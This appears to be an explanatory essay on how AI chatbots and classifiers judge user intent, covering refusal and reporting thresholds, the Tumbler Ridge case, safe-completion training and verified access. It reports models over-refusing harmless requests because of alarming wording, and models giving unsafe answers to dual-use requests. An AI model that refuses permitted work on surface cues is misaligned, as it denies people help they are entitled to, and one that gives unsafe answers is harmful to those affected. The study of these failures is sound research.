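Training may do more than instructions to help models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Many companies use a safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests for harm, and most classifiers label a request directly. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to write a sentence about what the user was trying to achieve before choosing the label. Six students wrote example sentences for 1,275 requests, chosen because an automatic classifier was unsure about them.

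The most useful comparison is between two classifiers that started from Llama 3.1 8B and had to state an intention. During training, the researchers rewarded both for correct labels, and rewarded one of them also for intentions that matched the students' sentences. They then measured F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of harmful requests a classifier catches with the share of requests it flags that are harmful.

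| Classifier | Average F1 on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 0.749 |
| Rewarded for correct labels | 0.818 |
| Rewarded for correct labels and intentions | 0.836 |
| GPT-5.4, without special training | 0.815 |

Rewarding the right intention added 0.018, much less than the rest of the training did. With this reward, F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958 on the benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous and their harmful counterparts, but fell slightly on two others.

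A model can state the intention correctly and still choose the wrong label. An earlier version of the classifier sometimes described a harmless purpose in almost the same words as the best version, but labelled the request harmful, apparently because of alarming words. About 30% of the earlier version's mistakes remained after all three more advanced training methods the researchers checked. Many of these mistakes involved disguised requests or dual-use requests, which someone could plausibly make for either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

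A much larger dataset doesn't necessarily contain better information about intentions. In *IntentionReasoner*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on about 163,000 requests, but another language model wrote the descriptions of what the users intended. They report an average F1 of 0.994, compared with 0.779 for the best existing classifier. This gap is weak evidence about which system understands users better, because they scored the two differently. Their system can rewrite a borderline request to make it safer, and they counted an error on a harmless request only if the system refused it outright. For the existing classifiers, they counted an error whenever a harmless request was labelled harmful.

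### What the labels leave out

The students who worked with Ferrao and colleagues didn't know what the senders wanted either. They saw only the text and had instructions not to assume anything about the sender's motives beyond it. They typically spent about a minute on each request.

In one request, a user asked for an insult for someone with a hairy back. The annotator wrote that the user wanted ways to insult someone, and labelled the request completely harmful. That description fits the wording, but the label would be the same whether the user was a bully, a comedy writer or a man with a hairy back planning a joke about himself.

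The students often disagreed with each other about whether a request was harmful. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their labels also differed from the dataset's original ones for 27.5% of the requests. A classifier that matched every original label would therefore be only 72.5% accurate when judged by the students' labels, although nothing about the senders had changed. Some disagreement is unsurprising because the researchers had deliberately chosen hard cases.

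Benchmark labels record how annotators interpret a request, which may differ from what a real sender wanted. Researchers wrote many benchmark requests as test items, so those requests have no real sender whose intention could be compared with the label.

A model's d′ of 3 on these safety benchmarks can't be compared with the 0.24 that people achieve when judging lies, because the benchmark's labels and the model's decisions both depend mainly on the same words. In the lie-detection studies, the researchers knew which statements were false from information the judges didn't have.

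Better data would link each request to evidence of what its sender wanted. Researchers could get that evidence in three main ways:

- **Asking the sender.** Researchers could ask people privately what they wanted soon after they sent a request, much as Ickes asked people what they had been thinking. This would work well for ordinary misunderstandings, but someone planning a fraud has every reason to lie.
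- **Assigning a purpose.** Researchers could give volunteers a harmless or harmful purpose and have them write requests that conceal it. The right answer would then be known, as it is in Wavelength, but a volunteer pretending to be a fraudster may not write like one.
- **Following later conduct.** A company might discover that someone used its chatbot to run a scam. Such records mostly cover people who were caught, and they don't reveal what someone would have done with an answer the chatbot refused to give.

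Tracking people's later conduct would also require linking their private conversations to what they did elsewhere, which many users would object to. Harmful purposes are rare, so the samples would have to be very large. If one sender in 1,000 had a harmful purpose, researchers would need to follow about 100,000 senders to find 100 who did.

### Can a model do better than people with the same text?

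A model can do better than people if the text contains clues that people don't use. In the game that Sikos and colleagues studied, the speakers' choice of words contained such clues. The combined system that Gelpí and colleagues tested beat people on one type of question about goals. In both cases, people scored below the accuracy ceiling, the best score that any judge could reach from the evidence.

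The information a model has limits how accurately it can infer intent. If 100 people send the same sentence and five of them have a harmful purpose, a model that sees only the sentence can be right about at most 95 of them, which it achieves by assuming that everyone's purpose is harmless.

Training on annotators' labels makes it harder for a model to learn clues that people miss. A model trained on many annotators' labels can still outperform a typical annotator, because the annotators' random mistakes partly cancel out, but it will also learn the mistakes they share. A benchmark that uses annotators' labels as the correct answers may not reveal those shared mistakes. If the labels match senders' real purposes 80% of the time, a model that always identified the real purpose would score 80%, while one that reproduced the labels would score 100%.

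An account's history can raise the limit on how accurately a model can infer intent, because it adds evidence that isn't in the request. Suppose a novelist and a fraudster both ask how bank scams work. If the novelist has spent months working on chapters with the chatbot and the fraudster recently asked it for pensioners' phone numbers, the chatbot could tell them apart by their histories. How much history helps in practice is uncertain, because Gupta and Tanwisuth, and Ferrao and colleagues, tested models on single requests. In the lie-detection studies, judges did only slightly better if they had already seen or heard the speaker.

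History is also least useful against people who prepare, because a fraudster can open a new account that looks like any honest newcomer's. A longer history can even make some mistakes worse, as it did for the reader who misunderstood the columnist. A crime novelist may ask many questions about poisons and forged passports, and a system that took the first one as a sign of bad intent could count each later one as further evidence.

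## How sure must a system be of bad intent before it refuses or reports someone?

A system that sees only a person's words will sometimes be wrong about what that person wants, so its operators must decide how much suspicion is enough to act on. Requiring near certainty lets most harmful people through, while acting on faint suspicion hurts a lot of harmless people. The right level depends on how bad each mistake would be and how common harmful purposes are.

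### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that someone has a harmful purpose. C1 is the cost of a wrong accusation or refusal, and C2 is the cost of a missed harm. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C2. Acting is therefore better on average when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2, which rearranges to:

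p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a wrong refusal is as bad as a missed harm, the system should refuse when a harmful purpose is more likely than not. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad, it should refuse when the probability of a harmful purpose is above 1%.

The locksmith's customer who asked about marks had a one in six chance of being a burglar. Suppose turning away an honest customer does 1 unit of harm and letting a burglar in does 20. The locksmith should then refuse anyone whose chance of being a burglar is above 1/21, or about 5%, which includes this customer. Refusing everyone who asks about marks would turn away 20 honest customers, for 20 units of harm, while helping them all would let in four burglars, for 80 units.

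The suspicion that justifies refusing these customers is too weak to justify reporting them to the police. If a police interview does 30 units of harm to an honest customer, the threshold for reporting rises to 30/50, or 60%. Reporting all 24 customers would do 600 units of harm to the honest ones and prevent 80 units of harm from burglary.

C2 should include only the harm that refusing or reporting would prevent. If half the burglars who are turned away find another locksmith, a refusal prevents an average of 10 units of harm per burglar instead of 20, and the threshold for refusing rises to about 9%. Likewise, a chatbot prevents little harm by refusing to repeat information that is in every public library.

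Some people object to adding up harms in this way, because an innocent person suffers for the benefit of others. Criminal courts demand much stronger evidence than the locksmith needs. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take his ratio as the relative harm of the two errors, C1 is ten times C2 and the threshold is 91%.

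### When almost everyone is harmless

A threshold is only useful if the system can estimate p, which depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a system has a d′ of 2.4, roughly average for the models Gupta and Tanwisuth tested, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. A million requests then include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones. The table shows what happens as the operator requires more evidence before flagging a request.

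| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Harmful requests caught | False flags per million requests | Flags that are right | Chance that a borderline flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (neutral criterion) | 88% | about 115,000 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 53% | about 10,000 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 24% | about 1,000 | 20% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9% | about 100 | 48% | 30% |

At the neutral criterion, a borderline request is equally probable from either group. The system catches 88% of harmful requests, but more than 99% of its flags are wrong because harmless requests are so much more common. A stricter criterion makes each flag more likely to be right but misses more of the harmful requests. In the last row, nearly half the flags are right, but the system misses nine out of ten harmful requests.

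The last column connects this table to the cost rule. Choosing a criterion means deciding what to do about borderline requests. At the neutral criterion, a borderline request has only a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful, so flagging it makes sense only if a missed harm is at least 999 times as bad as a false flag. In the second row, a missed harm must be at least about 67 times as bad.

These figures depend on d′, which comes from benchmark labels that may not match what senders really want. The lower rows also assume that scores follow the bell curves even at their far ends, and real scores may not.

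The base rate also varies widely between kinds of harm. When ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, Platformer reported OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of them, or about 1.2 million people, expressed suicidal intent in a given week. People planning a mass attack must be far rarer. If there were 100 of them among the 800 million, a system that caught every one and wrongly flagged only one user in 100,000 would still flag 8,000 harmless people, and only about one flag in 80 would be right.

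A second review can reduce false alarms. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how trained staff assess flagged conversations in context, including the user's behaviour over time. Suppose staff review the flags in the second row of the table, which include about 530 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones. If they too have a d′ of 2.4 and wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless requests, they will confirm about 280 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, so 74% of the confirmed flags will be right. But the two stages together will catch only 28% of the harmful requests. The calculation assumes that the staff have fresh evidence. If they react to the same alarming words as the software did, they will repeat many of its mistakes.

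### Everyone who might send the same message

A chatbot that receives identical messages from different people, with nothing else to go on, has no basis for treating them differently, so its choice of response is effectively a policy for all of them. The constitution for Claude (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, therefore recommends that the model imagine everyone who might plausibly send the message and ask which response would be best across the whole group.

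If 1,000 people ask a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, perhaps 999 of them want to avoid an accident and one wants to hurt somebody. The chatbot should answer, because the information helps keep the 999 safe and tells the other person little that isn't already printed on the bottles.

Anthropic adds that some tasks are so dangerous that the model should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the result. That threshold implies that a single misuse would be about a million times as bad as a wrong refusal. Other tasks are fine even if most senders have bad intentions. For example, if 600 of 1,000 students who ask for the plot of a novel want to avoid reading it for class, refusing would do little to stop them and would inconvenience the other 400.

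Considering everyone who might send a request also affects how a chatbot should refuse it. If the chatbot refuses when even one sender in a million would misuse the answer, nearly everyone it turns away is harmless, so a refusal that sounds like an accusation will insult almost all of them. The chatbot can decline because the answer could be used to cause harm, without suggesting that this person would use it that way.

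The exercise also works for reports, though it often leads to a different conclusion. Refusing 1,000 people to stop one may be reasonable, but sending the police to 1,000 homes to find that one person is much harder to justify.

The chatbot has to guess who the senders are. A question about picking locks probably comes from a different mix of people on a training site for locksmiths than on a general chatbot. The policy can also change the mix, because people with a harmful purpose will go wherever they get answers.

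### Refusing, banning and calling the police

A wrong refusal usually delays a harmless person by a few minutes. A novelist who can't get an answer about poisons can rephrase the question or look in a book. A wrong ban is worse, because she may lose months of work stored in the account, though she can appeal and perhaps get it back. A wrong report to the police can lead to a search, an arrest or a dangerous confrontation, which an apology can't undo.

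OpenAI separates these steps similarly. It trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions that could meaningfully enable violence. Staff can ban an account for breaking the company's rules, and most such cases stay between OpenAI and the user. OpenAI investigates more serious cases further and notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

A system can take milder steps when it is less sure of bad intent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) lists several that OpenAI announced in October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. If ChatGPT ends a crime writer's chat by mistake, the writer can start another, so OpenAI doesn't need to be very sure before ending one.

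The benefits of the three actions also differ. A refusal withholds one answer, and a ban withholds one company's product. Only the police can visit a dangerous person and take away a gun, so a report may prevent much more harm than a refusal, which lowers its threshold. If a report would prevent a harm 100 times as bad as a wrongful police visit, the threshold is only about 1%. For a threat to break a neighbour's window, the threshold could easily be above 50%. A company therefore needs different thresholds for different harms as well as for different actions.

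The cost rule also helps explain why companies ask whether a risk is imminent. Waiting may bring better evidence, with little risk if an attack is months away but serious danger if it is tomorrow. But the company can gather that evidence only while it can still see what the person writes, and banning a suspected user's account cuts it off.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a young woman in British Columbia. Staff reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report her. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, later wrote to Canadian ministers that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold, based on what it could see at the time.

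On 10 February 2026, the woman, who was 18, killed her mother and another relative at home in the town of Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 other people were injured, and also covered the ban and the lack of a referral. The Associated Press (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that it had considered alerting the police.

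OpenAI learned only after the attack, when her name became public, that she had used a second account. O'Leary told the ministers that the company had already begun to loosen its criteria for referrals. A user no longer had to mention a target, a means and a time before OpenAI would treat a risk as imminent. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June.

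In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, replied that the apology was "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

Families of the victims sued, and on 2 September people who had been present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints. These new plaintiffs accuse OpenAI's executives of caring more about the company's public image than about public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia and the local school board filed their own lawsuit in California on 21 September. The province argues that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It wants money for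 costs such as policing, mental health care and a new school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

The main legal claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case about a student who told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person their patient threatens. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, points out that no court has applied this duty to an AI company and that the province's factual allegations are untested.

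The lawsuit alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police, and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) traces this claim to whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. If the claim is true, the staff recognised the danger, but the leaders required more evidence before reporting it. In signal detection terms, the problem would have been the criterion rather than discriminability. If OpenAI's account is complete, the conversations didn't contain enough to distinguish her from other people who write about violence.

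The chat logs may help to settle this. OpenAI refused to give them to the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). It has also gone to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents about the case (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, finding no compelling reason to keep the rest secret (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

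### The case for reporting sooner

People who want a lower threshold can argue that failing to report a future killer is much worse than reporting a harmless person. If it is 1,000 times as bad, a report is justified once the chance that the person is dangerous reaches about 0.1%. Even if it is only 20 times as bad, a 5% chance is enough.

A company also needs only enough evidence to justify a police check before it reports someone, which is much less than an arrest would require. The police can find out whether the person owns a gun, speak to the family and look up earlier calls to the address, none of which a chatbot company can do. Suppose OpenAI reports people who have a 5% chance of planning an attack, and police checks find signs of preparation in 80% of real cases and 2% of harmless ones. When the checks find such signs, the probability rises to 68%.

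The old requirement for a target, a means and a time is also hard to defend. Someone planning an attack has no need to tell a chatbot the date, so a missing date is weak evidence that there is no plan. OpenAI has accepted this and dropped the requirement.

On 3 December 2026, a group called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to ask for more safeguards. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 prosecutors from across the United States signed the letters. They wrote that many AI platforms fail to flag or end conversations with "clear red flags", or to alert the police to significant risks. They want companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms, and to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams.

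The prosecutors also complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI says it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks. They disagree partly about who decides what is credible, since a mandatory rule would leave the company less room to judge each case.

The argument from C2 is weaker if reports often fail to prevent anything. In *Tarasoff*, the therapist had asked the campus police to detain the student. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. If a report stops only one attack in ten, C2 should be a tenth as large, and a threshold of 0.1% becomes 1%. British Columbia may be right that one call would have been enough, but the attack came eight months after the ban, and nobody knows what the police would have found in June.

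### The case against

OpenAI wrote in *Community safety report and new protections for teens* (30 October 2026) that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plans. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the post doesn't include the number of referrals that led to arrests or charges, or a comparison with earlier quarters.

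One of the two examples that OpenAI linked to shows how seriously a report can affect the person it names. Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to the Brazilian government. The police accused him of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody, then went home with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

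The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If the farmer was dangerous, the report could have saved a child's life. But if the lawyer is right about the replies, investigators couldn't see what the farmer was responding to, and that context might change how a grim message reads.

More reports would be unlikely to overwhelm the police at present. Even if ChatGPT still had only 800 million users, 200 referrals in three months would be one for every 4 million of them. Ten times as many referrals would be 2,000 in three months, spread across all the countries where people use it. Lower accuracy is a more serious worry than volume, because the additional reports would be about people whose conversations looked less alarming.

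Human review also reduces privacy, mostly for people who are never reported. To find more dangerous users, a company has to flag more conversations and have staff read them. In the example with a neutral criterion, staff would read about 115,000 harmless requests out of every million. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two users allege that OpenAI misled people about how private their conversations were.

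Reporting might also lead some of the 1.2 million people who express suicidal intent to ChatGPT each week to keep quiet for fear of a police visit. ChatGPT would then no longer direct them to crisis lines or encourage them to contact someone they trust. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* similarly warned that therapy patients who couldn't rely on confidentiality would avoid treatment, and that violence might increase as a result. It is unclear how many chatbot users would react this way, but even 1% of that group would be 12,000 people a week.

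If the threshold for reporting were lower, people with violent plans might stop mentioning them too, which would leave less evidence to judge by. But many people in a crisis don't plan what they write so carefully, and they are also the people a visit might help most.

On balance, there is a good case for a lower threshold than the one OpenAI applied in June 2025, at least for threats to life. OpenAI has moved in that direction, and its reports are still very rare. How much lower the threshold should be depends on how often the reports are right, which the published figures don't show.

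### What one missed case can reveal

The Tumbler Ridge attack shows that OpenAI's procedure could miss a killer, but not how often it did. To estimate that, we would need to know how many other accounts looked like hers. If staff had banned 20 similar accounts without calling the police, one attack among them would suggest a risk of about 5%, and reporting all 20 would probably have been right. If they had banned 20,000, one attack would suggest a risk of one in 20,000, and reporting them all would have sent police to 19,999 people who never attacked anyone.

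A good procedure will also produce misses. In the third row of the earlier table, the system misses about three-quarters of harmful requests, and that could still be the best available choice if false flags are bad enough. So a miss doesn't show that the threshold was wrong, though the staff or their managers may still have misjudged the evidence they had.

The chat logs could show whether they did, but everyone who reads them will know what happened later, so hindsight bias will make the warning signs look clearer than they were. Hindsight bias also affects OpenAI's statement that it would report the account today. A fairer test would be to mix her conversations from before the ban with those of other banned users, remove the names, and ask reviewers who don't recognise the case which accounts they would report.

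The public is also more likely to hear about a company's failure to report someone who later kills than about its report of a harmless person, which the police may close without anyone else knowing. A report that prevents an attack can look like a false alarm because the attack never happens.

Neither the 200 referrals nor a single shooting is therefore enough to judge whether the system works. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. To estimate the error rate, readers would need to know what the police found after each referral, and what became of the people OpenAI flagged but didn't report. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to any particular metrics.

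## What can a system do besides guess the intention?

A locksmith who can't tell whether a customer is a burglar has choices besides explaining how to open the door and refusing. He can offer to come and open it himself, ask questions, verify the customer's identity, or check his records for an earlier job at that address. An AI system can similarly limit what its answer contains, ask what the person means, verify who they are, or consider what they have written before.

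### Judging the answer instead of the person

OpenAI used to train its models to decide from a request whether to answer in full or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI show that this approach was fragile. They asked an earlier model, o3, the same technical question in two wordings. It fully answered the neutral-sounding version and refused the more suspicious-sounding one.

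Their alternative is safe completion, which limits an answer by what its content could enable, not by a verdict on the person asking. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without usable instructions, and a refusal that suggests something safer. It then practises on its own responses, and each one earns a reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

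The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. A response that follows OpenAI's content policy gets 1 for safety, and a serious violation gets 0. A response can be helpful by doing what the person asked or by offering a good alternative.

Suppose a woman asks how to get into her late father's email account. She may be settling his affairs, or she may be lying so that she can read her ex-husband's messages. The invented scores below compare three possible responses.

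| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to get past the password | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refuses and says nothing else | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Explains how to apply to the email provider as next of kin | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Because the reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, an answer's helpfulness can't make up for its danger. The third response is best whether or not she is telling the truth. The provider will probably ask for a death certificate, so the model doesn't have to judge her story.

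The person's intention still matters if they reveal it. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse anyone who clearly says they want to cause harm, even if it would give someone else the same general information. A careful criminal can avoid this refusal by not mentioning their purpose.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained to give safe completions, but those two models differ in many other ways. Each model responded four times to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Another model graded the responses and sorted the prompts by how harmful their purpose appeared from the wording alone.

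| Apparent purpose | Matched pair: safety | Matched pair: helpfulness of safe answers (1 to 4) | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Harmful | About the same | Gain of more than 1 | 10 points higher |

Helpfulness rose most for requests that sounded harmful, partly because of the grading scale. A bare refusal scored 1, safety advice scored 2 and a relevant safe alternative scored 3, so a model could gain a point by adding safety advice to its refusal. Safety on harmful requests about illegal activity fell slightly in the matched experiment, although the researchers think the additional failures were probably less serious.

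People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy judged answers to 2,000 of the prompts and broadly agreed with the automatic grader. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for its refusal-trained counterpart. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

The researchers also tested 620 prompts about biological risks. The matched models were equally safe, and the one trained on safe completions was about half a point more helpful. The grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in about 15% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, compared with 43% of o3's.

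### The same task with three purposes

In a sample of real prompts, the harmful requests may concern different tasks from the harmless ones, so a model can seem to respond to the purpose when it is responding to the topic. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 115 matched sets of prompts. Each set has harmless, dual-use and harmful versions of one task, with about the same level of detail, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four computer science students reviewed them.

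The researchers tested 20 models and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, with unsafe answers getting 0. This score is nearly the same product of helpfulness and safety as OpenAI's reward. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56, and the average across all models was 0.42. A perfect average isn't realistic, because a model can safely do little for someone with an openly harmful purpose. But even for dual-use requests alone, the average was only 0.48.

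The larger losses in that shortfall came from unsafe answers rather than too much caution. When a model answered both the harmless and the dual-use version of a task safely, it scored only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version.

Models were also inconsistent. A model that gave one unsafe answer in every set of three would be safe two-thirds of the time but never across a whole set. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was more often safe across a whole set. When the researchers reworded the dual-use requests, models answered all five wordings safely in 53% of sets and all five unsafely in 21%. In the other 25%, safety depended on the wording, much as it had with o3. Only three of the 20 models came from OpenAI, so this isn't a direct test of its training method.

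Uppaal and colleagues then looked at how the models had answered the dual-use requests. Very few answers were refusals, which the table leaves out.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General answer to the original question | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original question | 22% | 52% |

Suppose someone asks how thieves get past a shop's alarm. A general answer might leave out the steps but still name the alarm's weak points, which may be all a thief needs. A model could instead recast the task as helping a shopkeeper test the alarm and train the staff. The models in the table chose how to answer, so the comparison isn't an experiment. They may have kept to generalities when a request was especially risky, which would make general answers look worse than they are. Even so, the 58% figure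 seriously undermines the assumption that an answer without instructions is safe.

Better guesses about intention would prevent only some of these failures. The researchers showed each model the dual-use requests it had answered unsafely and asked what sort of response would be appropriate. Sometimes the model wrongly chose an unrestricted answer. In other cases, it correctly chose a limited one, although its original answer had gone beyond those limits. GPT-5.4's failures were more often of the second kind.

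The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model graded the answers. On dual-use requests, its harm ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while individual people differed from the rest by 0.56. The prompts were also artificial, and each conversation ended after one answer.

### Asking what the person wants

If a request is unclear, a system can ask about it. When Gupta and Tanwisuth told models to do this, the share of replies that asked for clarification rose from 32% to 47%, but the models became no better at separating unsafe requests from safe ones. Nobody answered the models' questions, so the test didn't measure how the models would use the answers.

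*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when users explain why they are asking. The researchers started with 398 requests that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose, and simulated 5,970 conversations to test 14 models. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that she is taking a marketing course. For each request, they listed the information the user would need, about 18 items on average, and counted how many the model provided.

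| What the user wrote | Needed information provided (range across models) |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 11–38% |
| The request and its purpose in one message | 25–72% |
| Several messages that didn't explain the purpose | 15–50% |
| Several messages, at least one of which did | 37–75% |

Explaining the purpose clearly helped, but replies to complaints about a refusal contained less of the needed information than a model's average reply. The longer conversations have an advantage over the single message because several replies can cover more of the list than one.

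When users explained themselves, the share of conversations with a harmful answer also rose in all 14 models, by 4 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 56 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some of this increase may come from the length of the conversations, because Zheng and colleagues compared the first reply with the worst reply in the whole conversation. Simply explaining the purpose raised the harm score less than half as much as repeating the request with a harmless reason attached.

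The simulated users were always honest, but a real impostor could type the same explanation about a marketing course. When a system can't check the explanation, asking should help much less with people who are prepared to lie.

Asking about a person's purpose is also useful if the system then limits its answer to that purpose. The marketing student needs to know how a celebrity builds a recognisable style and how parody accounts identify themselves, but not how to fool the celebrity's followers. If she lied about her purpose, she still gets only the marketing information.

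### Answering several readings at once

Instead of taking up the user's time with questions, a system can answer several readings of a request. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to list up to five readings and give an answer for each. In one example, a user asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget might apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers, so the model writes a database query for each reading and labels each query with the reading it answers.

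During training, the reward for an ambiguous request was the share of all valid answers that the model found. For a clear request, it was the share of the model's answers that were valid. The model therefore earned half the reward if it answered only one of two valid readings, or if it added a wrong answer to the right one when the request was clear.

On ambiguous questions about a passage of text, a model trained to list the possible readings found every valid answer 61% of the time. The best model that was only instructed to list them found every valid answer 50% of the time, though it was far larger. On ambiguous database requests, the trained model found every valid answer 74% of the time. Its answers about passages were also closer to the correct ones than those of a system that asks clarifying questions, but the two systems used different underlying models, so this doesn't show that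 listing is better than asking.

One drawback of giving several answers is that users would have to read alternatives they didn't need. When a question about a passage had a single reading, only 41% of the trained model's answers were valid.

Saparina and Lapata didn't test harmful requests, where listing the readings could defeat its purpose. Listing can settle what the words mean, but it can't determine what the person will do with the answer. If a chatbot answered the question about the father's email once for a grieving daughter and once for someone breaking into an account, either person would get both answers.

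### Verifying who is asking

Some harmless people need the details that a safe completion leaves out. A security tester may have to build a working attack to find out how dangerous a flaw is. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core software of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Such results could help defenders repair the software or help criminals break into it.

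AI companies increasingly handle uncertainty about intentions by checking who the user is. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI made this shift in April. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers in Daybreak Red, its programme for simulated attacks and other advanced work. A separate level, Daybreak Blue, covers defensive work such as reviewing code. Google gives vetted defenders a version of Gemini 4 Argon without the usual cybersecurity restrictions.

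Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access to its Claude models.

| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations only | Two weeks, but currently longer |
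| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations only | None |

Anthropic requires individuals to have a paid plan and government photo ID, and may ask for a live selfie. OpenAI also checks individuals' ID. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI has required individuals to log in with a key stored on a physical device since 1 September 2026. This makes it harder for a criminal to take over an approved person's account.

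These rules are hardest on people without an institution. An independent researcher can't get Red Team Access, however skilled. A small testing firm without a recognised credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of its recent work. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds that organisations may be turned down because of the legal environment they operate in or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and an honest applicant can't do much about either.

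Money can solve part of the problem. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published in September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. That should help a hospital with a small security budget more than it would help a skilled researcher with no employer.

Verification can also hurt honest people who can't pass it. When the locksmith asked for proof of address, about 8% of the customers without it were burglars, compared with 1% of all his customers. If the share of malicious users similarly rises among an AI company's unverified users, and the company becomes stricter with them, the honest testers among them will find it harder to get help than before.

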